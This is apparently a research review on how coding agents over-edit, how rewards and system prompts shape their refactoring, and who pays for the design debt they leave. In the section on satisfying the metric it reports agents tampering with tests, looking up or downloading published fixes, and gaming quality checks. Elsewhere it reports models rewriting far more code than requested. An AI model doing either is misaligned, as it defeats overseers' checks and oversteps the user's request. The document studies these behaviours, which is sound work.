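When rewarded only for correctness, the model fixed more bugs but rewrote far more code. In one Python task, a function rounded numbers ending in .5 the wrong way, and fixing it required changing only two lines. The model trained for correctness alone rewrote the whole function and introduced new errors, while the model trained to make small edits changed only those two lines.

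This is direct evidence that a test-based reward can change how much a model edits. It seems to conflict with the worked example, in which the outcome reward favoured the minimal patch, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. Rewriting a short, self-contained function can be an easier way to fix it than finding the fault. In a large project, a rewrite is riskier because other code depends on the function. Ke and colleagues studied only single functions, so their result may not carry over to agents working on whole projects.

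The most capable models also over-edit, or change more than the fix requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. Half of the repairs required changing only a single token. In one case where a one-line fix was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required.

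Zhu and colleagues measured the excess as the fraction of the function that the model changed, minus the fraction that the known fix changed. To check whether a large excess meant needless editing, one person reviewed 100 correct repairs with a large excess. The reviewer found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be reasonable alternative fixes, and considered 4 unclear.

Most of this extra editing isn't the kind of refactoring a maintainer might want. Among 530 heavily rewritten but passing repairs, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% solved the problem from scratch instead of patching the existing code. In 34.7%, the model changed the function's outputs or side effects, so those changes weren't refactoring. An agent can therefore over-edit and still leave needed refactoring undone, for example by adding checks around one copy of the shop's discount rule without removing the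 duplicate.

Models may also edit code more heavily when they didn't write it. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) found that models made more and larger edits to another model's code than to their own. Teams that switch between coding assistants would see this regularly.

### Training models to make smaller edits

Models over-edit less when asked to preserve the original code. When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. It fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings, and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's edits barely changed because they were already small. So models often make large edits by default even though they can make smaller ones.

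Larger models didn't reliably make smaller edits. In one family of Qwen models, the excess was 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to make minimal repairs. A failed repair earned −0.2, and a passing one earned:

reward = 0.1 − excess edit

A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a broken one. On kinds of fault absent from the training data, the model's average excess was 0.050, compared with 0.189 for a version trained only on correctness. It also repaired more functions (78.2% against 73.5%), and its score on a general coding benchmark stayed about the same.

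Training the model to imitate minimal fixes worked much less well. It repaired 93.2% of functions with familiar kinds of bugs but only 45.8% of those with new kinds, and its general coding score fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. The habit of making minimal fixes carried over better when the model learned it through reinforcement learning. On real Java bugs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way changed an average of 34.5 tokens instead of 40.3, and its success rate barely changed, at about 15%.

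This reward suits the planted bugs because they were designed so that the best repair is small. In everyday work, it would also penalise an agent for merging the shop's duplicated discount rules, even if the change would help the next programmer. Zhu and colleagues deliberately leave architectural refactoring out of their study. It is not yet known whether a model trained to make small edits would refactor well when asked.

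### Rewarding quality as well as correctness

Some laboratories train agents on judgements of quality as well as test results. Dong and colleagues, mostly at Xiaomi, built GAGAR to train the company's MiMo models. A grading agent reads all the attempts at a task, inspects the repository and ranks the patches that passed. It scores each patch on its approach, precision, minimality, side effects and consistency with the existing code. Credit then shifts from lower-ranked patches to higher-ranked ones, normally without changing the total for passing patches.

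The written criteria list "unrelated refactoring" as a sign of low quality, alongside redundant helper functions. A patch with a confirmed unrequested rewrite goes into the lowest tier, where it carries a fifth of the weight of the best patch. The criteria also reward reusing existing abstractions and fixing root causes, so a grader might approve of merging the two discount rules if the task is to change the discount, but would have less reason to if the task concerned shipping.

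After 28 training steps, the model trained with GAGAR solved 62.2% of the long tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 50.2% for the model trained on tests alone. Part of the gap arose because the model trained on tests alone got worse after step 20, when it had solved 58.5%. Claude Opus 5 also rated the GAGAR model's work higher, averaging 4.03 against 3.70. But Claude applied the same five criteria used in training, so its ratings show that the model learned to meet those criteria. They don't measure whether people would later find the code easier to change.

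Other graders also reward restraint. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build to test whether a patch is good enough to merge. Scope discipline is one of its criteria. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to explore the repository and write a task-specific checklist for scoring patches. Such a checklist could credit a useful refactoring, but only if the agent that writes it identifies the need for it.

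Another option is to base the reward on the output of an automatic code checker. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) combines unit tests with program analysis and assesses maintainability with MyPy, which checks Python code for type errors. Type errors are worth fixing, but MyPy wouldn't flag two correct copies of a discount rule.

### Learning to satisfy the metric

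Agents can learn to optimise any of these measures instead of improving the code. Kadam's review found that relying on a single automated quality signal encourages this kind of gaming. Some techniques produced fixes that passed the code checker but did not satisfy human reviewers, and some reinforcement learning produced trivial code, which contains little to criticise.

Kadam also reran ten techniques on four models and compared them with simply generating several solutions and keeping the one that ranks best. With equal computing budgets, the training-based techniques clearly beat this alternative only on the issue counts from their own code checkers. Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they targeted.

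An agent rewarded for lowering average cyclomatic complexity per function could earn that reward without removing duplicated code. In the shop's code, moving the discount rule into one shared function lowers the average from 2 to 1.33. Giving each function its own private discount helper would also lower the average, to 1.5, but would leave two copies of the rule to keep consistent.

Test-based rewards have the same weakness. The Qwen Team found agents looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. Better task filtering and monitoring during training cut the share of tasks that agents solved this way from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents downloading published fixes to pass the tests. Xiaomi added examples of this behaviour to an earlier stage of training to discourage it,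 then screened tasks and audited the model during reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding the next task

The worked example suggests a more direct reward, based on how well another agent can continue from the finished code. This reward is harder to earn with cosmetic changes, because private discount helpers wouldn't make the next price change any easier.

Researchers have already built tasks that could be used to reward an agent for how well later tasks go on the code it leaves behind. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses pairs of pull requests in which the second follows from the first. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) runs longer sequences and compares agents that build on their own earlier changes with agents that build on the developers' changes. Both papers use the later tasks only to evaluate agents,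 and nobody appears to have published a training run that uses such a reward.

Cost is one likely reason. In the worked example, refactoring raises later success from 0.50 to 0.60. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 400 follow-up runs of each version, by a standard statistical calculation. Training needs fewer runs per task because it can average over many tasks, but the signal would still be noisy and expensive.

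The choice of follow-up tasks also matters. If they always needed the code the agent had tidied, training would encourage refactoring everywhere. It would be better to draw the tasks from real sequences of changes, which include code that nobody touched again.

Longer training tasks might indirectly discourage some shortcuts that make code harder to extend. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) argues that short tasks can't cover the whole process of developing software and presents a way to build longer ones. If an agent has to extend its own code several times before it gets a score, an early shortcut can reduce its reward. However, each attempt also takes longer and costs more, and the score still doesn't reflect what happens to the code after the task ends.

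### Obedience, weak judgement or missing context

Agents seldom restructure code, possibly because training has taught them to do only what the user asks. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The criteria in GAGAR penalise unrelated refactoring, and every model that Zhu and colleagues tested edited less when given a short request to preserve the code.

Weak design judgement explains how agents refactor better than obedience or passivity does. On CodeTaste, agents seldom found the developers' refactoring even when they were asked to improve the code, so obedience can't explain the failure. Thillen and colleagues also cite a study in which language models found less than a fifth of the refactoring opportunities that people had proposed. Models aren't simply passive either, because they often make large changes that nobody requested while missing the structural change that would help.

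Models may already have some judgement about refactoring that they don't use. GPT-5.2 did better on CodeTaste when it planned first, though not by a clear margin. Training that rewards finishing the task does little to encourage such planning unless it helps the model pass the tests.

Missing context could also produce low scores. CodeTaste removes the commit history and cuts off network access so that agents can't look up the answer, but this also hides the record of why the code looks as it does. The Qwen Team points out that the real purpose of a change may depend on offline discussions, project conventions or what the maintainers expect. GPT-5.2 scored far higher with detailed instructions, but those instructions supplied both the background and the design decision, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two was missing.

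Two experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give agents the project's earlier history and discussions without telling them which refactoring to make. If scores rose sharply, missing context would be the main problem. They could also compare versions of one model from before and after instruction tuning, using the same harness and issues. If the tuned version made fewer useful unrequested refactorings but did just as well on request, that would be good evidence that the tuning had made it passive.

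## What agents are told about going beyond the request

Besides its training, an agent has standing instructions that the harness puts before every request. Several vendors have used them to discourage unrequested refactoring. The wording changes often, and models in the same product can have different instructions.

### Claude Code's rule against extra work

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat applications but not for Claude Code, as Willison (2026) points out, so outsiders rely on captures of the text the program sends to the model. *Claude Code System Prompt* is a full capture from 9 December 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model. It includes the rule "Don't add features, refactor code, or make 'improvements' beyond what was asked." It adds that a bug fix doesn't need a clean-up of the surrounding code, and that "three similar lines of code is better than a premature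 abstraction." The agent may still make changes that are "clearly necessary."

The prompt's restrictions mostly protect existing code, but it also includes some instructions for keeping the agent's own changes tidy. If something is no longer used, the agent should delete it completely, without leaving a comment in its place.

Anthropic probably added the rule against refactoring in autumn 2025. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the prompts before and after that September's release. The newer prompt's list of task instructions had shrunk from five items to one, about planning. By December, the list included the rule against refactoring. The timing fits the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November. In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer, for example by adding unnecessary abstractions, and suggests that developers counter this with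 wording nearly identical to the rule.

In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced strict limits on comments, for example, with an instruction to write code that matches the surrounding comments, naming and idiom. In notes on a conversation with the Claude Code team, Willison adds that putting examples in a system prompt is no longer best practice for models like Fable 5.

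Anthropic doesn't say whether it deleted the refactoring rule. Prompt captures in Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* suggest that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 received a stripped-down prompt, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received every rule.

The old wording also survives as optional text for developers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes a paragraph "to prevent unrequested tidying or refactoring at higher effort" (effort is the setting for how much work the model puts into a request), most of which closely follows the December prompt. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that this model can expand a task by adding steps or by applying its own judgement about what the task should be. It suggests instructing the model to mention a better approach in one sentence and then continue with the task as asked. Anthropic's guides to its newest models still address scope, with "initiative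 and scope" covered in the Sonnet 5.5 guide and "code ownership" in the Fable 5.2 guide.

### Codex and Gemini CLI

OpenAI and Google publish the source code of their command-line agents, so people can read the agents' prompts. In a 2025 version of the Codex prompt, OpenAI told the model to fix the root cause of problems and keep its changes minimal. It also told the model not to fix unrelated bugs or broken tests, though the model could mention them in its final message.

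Later OpenAI texts limit the scope of changes but strongly encourage the model to act. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable assumptions and not to end its turn with a clarifying question unless it is truly blocked. The same suggested prompt warns against speculative changes, but it also asks for a fix that covers "the root cause or core ask, not just a symptom or a narrow slice." A Codex prompt file that TechDevNotes reproduces tells the model to implement a change instead of only proposing it. An agent with these instructions has little reason to stop and ask whether the user wants a larger clean-up.

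*Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an online comparison with no date or product name, may show a more recent Codex prompt, as the wording resembles OpenAI's. The prompt instructs the agent to keep edits "closely scoped" to the modules and behaviour that the request implies, and to favour the project's existing helpers over new abstractions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI leaves more of these instructions to developers, advising them to specify when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

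In its 2025 prompt for Gemini CLI, Google put more emphasis on asking first. It told the model to include follow-up actions that the request directly implied, but to confirm with the user before doing anything significant beyond the request's clear scope.

All three companies therefore wanted agents to stay within the request. They differed more on what an agent should do after noticing a problem outside it. The 2025 Codex prompt let the agent mention the problem, Gemini CLI's told it to ask the user, and the December 2025 Claude Code prompt had no instruction for this case.

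*Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, a chapter by an outside reader of Claude Code's source code, describes an instruction included only in Anthropic employees' copies. It told the model to speak up if it spotted a bug next to the one the user asked about, because the model was "a collaborator, not just an executor." According to a comment in the code, the instruction had to go through an A/B test, in which some users get it and others don't, before a wider release.

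### The laboratories' published principles

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents on how their models should behave in general. They use these documents in training, so the principles can affect an agent even when the product's prompt leaves them out.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Rewriting an essay's argument when the user asked for better flow would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. In Anthropic's example, a user who asks for one bug fix probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants the bug fixed, it can voice its concern but should then follow the user's approach.

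OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, a model asked to transform a user's text or code should not alter anything the user didn't ask it to change. If the user's instructions seem to conflict with their broader goals, the model should briefly say so and then respect their decision. OpenAI also added a section on agents. Under it, agents should work within an agreed scope that covers acceptable side effects and when they must pause for approval.

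Neither company mentions duplicated code or poor structure in these passages. Deciding to report a bug is easy, because nearly everyone wants to hear about it. But whether three similar functions are a problem depends on the project, so an agent could follow both documents and still decide that the duplication isn't worth mentioning.

### Why vendors restrict scope

The vendors give few reasons for these rules, but the likely ones are practical. Each extra edit gives the reviewer more to check, as with the runaway patch that changed 89 files. Extra edits can also break working code, which may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found more failed builds among patches that included refactoring.

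Users also lose control when an agent widens a task. They may be saving the clean-up for later, or a colleague may be editing the same file. A user can refuse a proposed refactoring before anyone spends time on it, but once the agent has mixed it into a bug fix, somebody has to separate the two.

A vendor also has to write one prompt for everyone. Anthropic notes in its July article that standing instructions apply to many different requests and so can't be as specific as a single prompt. A blanket ban on refactoring is wrong for some projects, but users can see the harm from an unwanted refactoring the same day. The harm from leaving duplicate code in place may not appear for months, and few people would trace it to a line in a system prompt. User complaints will therefore tend to push vendors towards restraint, whichever mistake does more harm overall.

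### The case for tidying along the way

The December 2025 rule against refactoring beyond the request would seem odd to many good programmers. Fowler refactors as part of his other work, and the Eclipse programmers rarely made a commit just for refactoring. If agents do most of the programming and follow such a rule, someone will have to request structural work explicitly.

A strict rule also prevents agents from refactoring when it takes the least work. An agent that has just fixed a function has already read the code around it and run its tests, which a later session would have to do again.

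The comparison with a human engineer is limited because the engineer usually knows which parts of the code will change next, can ask a colleague, and will probably be there when the refactoring causes a problem. An agent in a new session often has none of these advantages. Permission to tidy code is less useful when the agent chooses refactorings poorly, and on CodeTaste agents seldom chose the one the developers had made.

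### One bug in three places

Suppose the shop decides who counts as a member with this function:

```python
def is_member(customer, today):
    return today < customer.membership_ends
```

Membership should include the last day, so `<` should be `<=`. Identical copies of the function exist in the code for checkout, quotes and returns. A user reports that members aren't getting their discount at checkout on their last day, and asks the agent to fix it. The agent finds all three copies. It could respond in four ways:

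| Response | Edits | Quotes and returns | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent minimal fix | One character in the checkout code | Unchanged | Nothing about the other copies |
| Fix plus a note | One character in the checkout code | Unchanged until somebody acts | Where the other copies are |
| Fix plus a question | One character, then more if the user agrees | Changed if the user agrees | Where the copies are, with an offer to fix them |
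| Full clean-up | One shared function, with edits in three files | Changed immediately | Depends on the agent's explanation |

The silent fix does what the user asked, and a reviewer can check it in seconds. But the shop now quotes a member the full price on the last day of their membership and charges them less at checkout. The agent knew about the other copies, but that knowledge will be lost after the session unless somebody reads the transcript.

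The full clean-up removes the duplication but also changes how quotes and returns behave, so it isn't purely a refactoring. The new behavior may be wrong, since the shop might deliberately end free returns a day early. In that case, the strict `<` in the returns code is correct, though it looks like the same bug. The agent could limit the risk by first merging the three copies with the old comparison, then changing the comparison in a separate commit. The user would still have to decide whether all three places should follow the same rule.

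A note is one extra sentence in the agent's closing message, such as "Quotes and returns have their own copies of this function, which I haven't changed." The user can then correct the other copies, ask for a merge or explain why returns are different. The constitution and the suggested instruction for Opus 5 also describe this behaviour.

A question gives the user the same information but can hold up the work. In its guide to Fable 5, Anthropic suggests telling unattended agents that asking "Shall I…?" mid-task will block the task, but that offering follow-up work at the end is fine. So the agent should finish the checkout fix and then offer the rest. For Opus 5, the suggested instruction is to ask only when different readings of the request would lead to materially different work. An apparent bug in the returns code that may be intended could qualify, but only if the agent is going to touch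 that code.

Suppose, as an invented example, that acting on a note takes the user 10 minutes, because they have to make a second request, and undoing an unwanted clean-up takes 30. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the clean-up, the note takes an average of 10*p* minutes of their time and the unrequested clean-up takes 30(1 − *p*). The clean-up takes less time only when *p* is above 0.75. An agent might reasonably be that confident in a project whose maintainers always merge duplicates, but it usually shouldn't be in an unfamiliar repository.

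The right scope also depends on how the request is worded. If the user had written that members lose their benefits on their last day, without mentioning checkout, correcting all three copies would be part of the job, and an agent that fixed only the checkout code would be reading the request too literally. OpenAI's instruction to cover the root cause supports correcting all three, which would take three one-character edits and no new function.

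Nobody may read the closing message of a scheduled job, so the agent should put its note in the pull request, where the reviewer will see it. If the agent lists every flaw it comes across, people will learn to skip the list. The duplicate `is_member` functions are worth mentioning because they contain the bug the user just reported, but an awkward variable name in the same file probably isn't.

### Restraint from the prompt or from the weights

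When an agent leaves duplicated code alone, an observer can't tell whether its training or its instructions are the reason. The effects of training are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and stay the same from one product to the next, but a vendor can change the instructions quickly. If the restraint comes from a sentence in the prompt, deleting that sentence might be enough to get more refactoring.

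Anthropic's guides suggest that how far an agent goes beyond the request depends partly on its prompt. The company describes Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Fable 5 as prone to some kind of unrequested work, and recommends instructions to limit it. Anthropic has also used Claude Code's prompt to correct a model's learned habit of writing too many comments. According to *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, its engineers marked one set of instructions in the source code for removal "once the model stops over-commenting by default."

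Training can also make agents less likely to go beyond the request. In its guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic says it trained them to follow instructions more precisely than earlier models, so customers who want "above and beyond" behaviour may have to request it. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* suggests that rules disappeared from the September 2025 prompt because training had made them unnecessary. This is a guess, and none of those rules concerned refactoring.

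If Product Compass's captures are right, Claude Code gives Sonnet 5 a long prompt and Fable 5 a short one, so comparing them there doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Benchmarks that use a different harness avoid Claude Code's prompt but introduce their own. Tian and colleagues ran the same models in every harness and found large differences between harnesses in how often the models refactored. The weights can't explain those differences, but the harnesses differ in their tools as well as their prompts, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

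A cleaner experiment would keep the model, tools and tasks the same and remove only the sentence about refactoring. Researchers could then repeat it with a second model:

effect of the rule = refactoring rate without it − refactoring rate with it

effect of the weights = difference between two models' rates under the same prompt

If a model refactored in 10% of patches with the rule and 25% without it, the rule would account for the difference of 15 percentage points. If the rate without the rule were also 10%, the restraint would have to come from the model's weights or another part of the prompt. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 10% to 25% takes about 100 attempts in each condition, and detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes nearly 700. The researchers should also count how often the agent reports a problem it doesn't fix, because a rule against refactoring might discourage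 reporting too.

Anthropic's tools already allow most of this. Its documentation for developers who build their own agents describes three starting points: Claude Code's full prompt, a minimal prompt that covers little beyond tool calls, and a custom prompt. A setting also selects the full prompt for models that would normally get the shorter version. Even with a custom prompt, the harness adds the project's instruction files and other reminders to the conversation. Researchers would need to switch those off, or log each request to see exactly what the model received.

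Nobody appears to have published this experiment for refactoring. The closest result is from Zhu and colleagues, who found that adding a line to the request and training the model each led to smaller edits. But they tested models on short functions with planted bugs, which had no structural problems to fix or report.

Before cutting over 80% of Claude Code's prompt, Anthropic checked the effect on its coding evaluations, but it hasn't published how the cut affected unrequested refactoring. It also hasn't published results from the planned A/B test of the line about neighbouring bugs, which would show whether one sentence is enough to make an agent report what it leaves alone.

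## Who pays for design debt after the agent's session ends

When an agent leaves a duplicated rule in the code, its session ends before anyone has to change that rule again, so somebody else does the extra work. Economists call situations like this externalities or moral hazard, but both terms fit coding agents only partly.

### Externality and moral hazard

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who made the decision. The usual example is a factory that dumps its waste into a river and harms the people downstream.

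Whether a shortcut in code creates an externality depends on who accepts it and who edits the code later. If the shop's owner prompts the agent and maintains the program alone, she bears all the consequences of the duplicated discount rule. Accepting it may have been a mistake, but it isn't an externality. If an employee prompts the agent and a colleague maintains the code, the extra work is external to the employee but stays inside the company. If customers get wrong invoices, the shortcut also harms people outside the company.

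Moral hazard means people take less care because someone else will pay for the damage and can't easily check how careful they were. For example, a driver with full insurance may park more carelessly. Poor code structure is similarly hard to check because the program still runs and passes its tests.

Allman (2012) writes in *Managing Technical Debt* that perhaps the worst difference between technical and financial debt is that a programmer who takes a shortcut can usually leave other people to deal with the consequences, "which encourages taking on debt." Allman was writing about human programmers, years before coding agents existed.

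Strictly, moral hazard requires someone who would act differently if they bore the costs themselves. An agent has no money or free time to lose, so who bears the future costs can't affect its behavior. The term better fits others involved, such as the employee who accepts the patch or the company that trains the model.

### Who pays for a shortcut

When an agent takes a shortcut, the person who prompted it gets a working patch sooner and has to deal with the consequences only if they come back to that code. Refactoring gives the reviewer more to read now and may never benefit them, so a small patch with duplicated code is easier to approve.

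The owner, meaning the person or organisation that must keep the software working, pays interest on every later change, in tokens or wages, and eventually pays off the debt itself. Allman also counts people who never touch the code: help-desk staff who answer the complaints, operations staff who keep the system running, and customers who lose work or business when it fails.

A vendor that charges per token earns revenue from the extra reading and editing that messy code requires, while one that charges a flat subscription pays for that extra computation itself, up to the plan's limits. Customers may leave if an agent gets slower on their project, but first they would have to trace the slowdown to patches from months ago. This gives some vendors a weak incentive to tolerate debt, but it isn't evidence that any of them do so deliberately.

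The literature review *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026) describes "ownership debt", in which nobody is sure who is responsible for logic that a model wrote. Only one of the sources it covers discusses the idea.

### Whether a model can bear a cost

Here, a model bears the consequences of design debt if the resulting problems later change how it behaves. This could happen through training, notes that carry over between sessions, or, in a looser sense, a trained concern for the people who will maintain the code.

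An outcome reward normally covers only what happens before the task ends, so problems that appear six months later don't affect it. The Qwen Team's training on users' reactions includes some consequences outside the tests, but those users couldn't react to problems that hadn't happened yet. If a vendor collected data on later problems, it would probably use the data to train a newer model rather than the one that wrote the code.

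Suppose a maintainer loses an hour to mismatched price quotes, then writes in the project's instruction file that the discount rule must stay in one place. The next agent can avoid the mistake, but only if it loads the file, and it may be a different model. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022) reports a similar concern about people, that developers never learn from their debt if others resolve it.

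A laboratory can also train a model to give weight to the next maintainer's interests, even if the model never faces the consequences of its work. Plenty of people work this way, such as a plumber who does a good job in a house they will never enter again. The experiments on edit size show that training can change how an agent works, at least in short functions.

But an agent can care about the maintainer without knowing what the maintainer will need. It has to guess whether the shop will ever change its discount, and it won't hear from this shop or any other customer if it guesses wrong.

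### When refactoring pays for the owner

Fowler's comparison of a clean-up with the interest it saves works in dollars as well as in days. Let *r* be the cost of refactoring now, *s* the saving on each later change and *n* the number of later changes that benefit. The owner gains when:

*n* × *s* > *r*

If the refactoring costs $2, saves $0.50 per change and ten changes follow, the owner spends $2 to save $5 and comes out $3 ahead. The break-even point is four changes. Each person involved may have a different *n*, though:

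| Who decides | Cost they count | Saving they count | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $2 | 10 × $0.50 = $5 | +$3 |
| Employee who will make three of the ten changes | $2 | 3 × $0.50 = $1.50 | −$0.50 |
| Contractor on a fixed fee who leaves after this task | $2 | $0 | −$2 |
| Owner who also pays for three minutes of review at $60 an hour | $5 | $5 | $0 |

The employee and the contractor would both skip the refactoring if the $2 came out of their own time or budget. Skipping it would make sense for each of them, but the owner would lose $3. A training reward that ignores later tasks likewise sets *n* to zero.

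In the last row, the agent's work costs only $2, but three minutes of a reviewer's time use up the whole gain. If people also have to read the code for later changes, *s* may be well above $0.50, so an estimate that counts only tokens can overstate or understate the gain.

An externality can also lead to too much refactoring. An employee who doesn't pay for the tokens might let the agent reorganise half the project, because the tidy result looks impressive and a colleague has to review it. The runaway patch that changed 89 files put this kind of burden on reviewers.

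The calculation also assumes that the refactoring works. If it delivers the saving with probability *a*, the owner gains when *a* × *n* × *s* exceeds *r*. With the figures above, *a* has to be over 40%, even if failed attempts do no harm. The low CodeTaste scores don't measure *a*, but they give little reason to assume that it's high. An agent that shared all of the owner's costs might therefore still do best to leave the code alone, since better incentives wouldn't improve its judgement.

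### People who also leave

Long before coding agents, software companies were leaving design debt to people who hadn't created it. Allman describes companies in which the best programmers write a system and then hand it to a maintenance team, whose members earn less and often have harder jobs. Managers reward developers more for speed than for maintainability, and by the time the debt causes serious problems, those developers may be on another project or at another company. Some don't realise they are taking on debt, because they have little experience of maintaining mature code.

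A contractor on a short job has even less reason to think about the tenth change. There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice. The terms of a customer's contract can also leave the software's owner with debt, according to the blog post *Contract restrictions can lead to technical debt* (2018), and careful programmers wouldn't prevent that.

Verdecchia, Sarri and Vicario (2026), in *That Developer Left the Project!*, call the debt that departing staff leave behind "turnover technical debt". It requires a component that only one or a few people wrote and that others struggle to understand. The debt does no harm until those people stop supporting the component and somebody has to change it. The paper opens with a research director who says of one component that "we are all afraid of touching it" because nobody understands it.

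Verdecchia and colleagues extend the idea to generated code that no developer has reviewed and understood. Such code has in effect already lost its author when the session ends. An absent author matters much less, though, if the code is easy to follow.

A trial study of PMD, an open-source code checker, included interviews with its two most active developers. One said you can assume that a piece of code's author no longer knows it after four weeks. If that is right, keeping the same staff protects a company less than it might seem. Still, somebody can ask the author what they remember, and complaints about the code may go to the author.

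### Whether developers repay the debt they admit

Programmers often mark a shortcut with a comment such as "TODO" or "hack". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. The project's history records who added and who removed each comment, so researchers can check whether programmers fix their own shortcuts.

People often appear to fix their own technical debt. *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado et al., 2017) found that developers in five open-source projects removed most of the comments in which they had acknowledged such debt, and that the person who had added a comment usually removed it. The median comment lasted about 18 to 172 days, depending on the project.

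Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, examined the same data more closely. After discarding duplicates and inconsistencies, they found that 2,243 of 3,727 comments (60%) had been removed, with the share ranging from 31% in one project to 85% in another. But 20% to 50% of the removals happened by accident, when somebody deleted the whole class or method containing the comment. Developers acknowledged only 8% of removals in the commit message.

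In 58% of the removals sampled for *Wait For It* (2019), the developer deleted a comment admitting technical debt without addressing the debt. Some of those shortcuts may have turned out to be good enough. Where they weren't, the next programmer inherits the problem without the warning.

Developers also report debt in issue trackers, where a team can see it and plan the work. *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (2020) covers 152 such items from the Hadoop and Camel projects. Developers had fixed 109 of them. The people who created the debt fixed 44.0% of these, those who identified it fixed 47.7%, and others fixed the remaining 8.3%. The others took much longer on average, but that average covers only nine items.

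Tan, Feitosa and Avgeriou (2021), in *Does it matter who pays back Technical Debt?*, ran a code checker, SonarQube, over the history of 36 Apache projects and recorded who introduced and who fixed each rule violation, rather than relying on admissions. They report that, averaged across projects, developers had introduced about half of the issues they fixed, roughly two-thirds in Python projects and one-third in Java projects. Counting every fixed issue equally lowers the share to 35% (23,897 of 68,951), probably because developers fixed their own issues less often in large projects with many developers and issues.

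Even among human developers, someone other than the author usually repays the debt. This didn't seem to delay the repair. Tan and colleagues found no significant difference in how long issues lasted between those fixed by their author and those fixed by someone else. In both groups, 80% of repaid design issues were fixed within a year, compared with 92% to 94% of repaid code issues.

It is less certain which types of debt developers are most likely to fix themselves. In Tan and colleagues' data, developers were least likely to fix their own test debt, but *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) ranks test debt as the type developers most often removed themselves.

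SonarQube's rules describe flaws that a competent programmer can recognise from the code, so the author's absence may not matter much. It may matter more for large design problems, because the reasons for an architectural decision often aren't in the code. In *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) traced 896 architectural problems in ten Apache projects from introduction to repair. Among problems fixed by someone other than the developer who introduced them, those in files that many developers had been changing tended to last longer. The link may not be causal, since a harder problem could both take longer to fix and draw in more people. The researchers recommend keeping the original developer involved where possible and writing down the reasons for the design.

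None of these studies isolates developers who have left, the closest human equivalent of an agent whose session has ended. Someone who fixes a colleague's debt may still be able to ask that colleague about it. The comparisons of repair times also leave out debt that nobody fixed, and a departure might do the most damage there.

### Whether the missing stake makes agents worse

Human programmers also escape the consequences of their shortcuts, so an agent's lack of a stake in the code is mostly a difference of degree. A human author is sometimes still around a month later, while a new agent session normally starts with only the code and the written record. The similarity doesn't show that the agent's lack of a stake is harmless, because staff turnover already causes problems for owners and agents could add to them.

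Professional standards might also replace self-interest as a reason to clean up code. The comment studies are consistent with this, since many developers do clean up after themselves, but the studies can't separate pride from convenience. A developer who removes their own "TODO" is often still working in that file and benefits from the repair. A model has to get the standard from training, where it can learn from what people have written about bad code without experiencing the problems itself. Applying the standard to a particular project is harder, and the CodeTaste results suggest that agents are weak at this.

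The strongest objection is that someone who builds a program alone with an agent, and keeps prompting it, bears the consequences of every shortcut they accept, so there is no externality. As their sessions become slower and more expensive, they have a strong reason to ask for a clean-up.

They may not know they need one, though. An extra $0.50 on each of ten changes is easy to miss, and a flat subscription hides it. A slow session can have other causes. Thirteen of the sources in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* describe people adopting AI suggestions quickly without understanding the implications. In one of its examples, a team's speed "looked incredible" until the bug reports arrived. A user who never reads the code can't easily connect today's bug with a patch from March. This lack of information would remain even if the person who made the decision bore all the consequences.

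### Waiting for cheaper agents

There is also a case for leaving the debt alone for now, because the same refactoring will cost less next year if agents keep getting cheaper and better.

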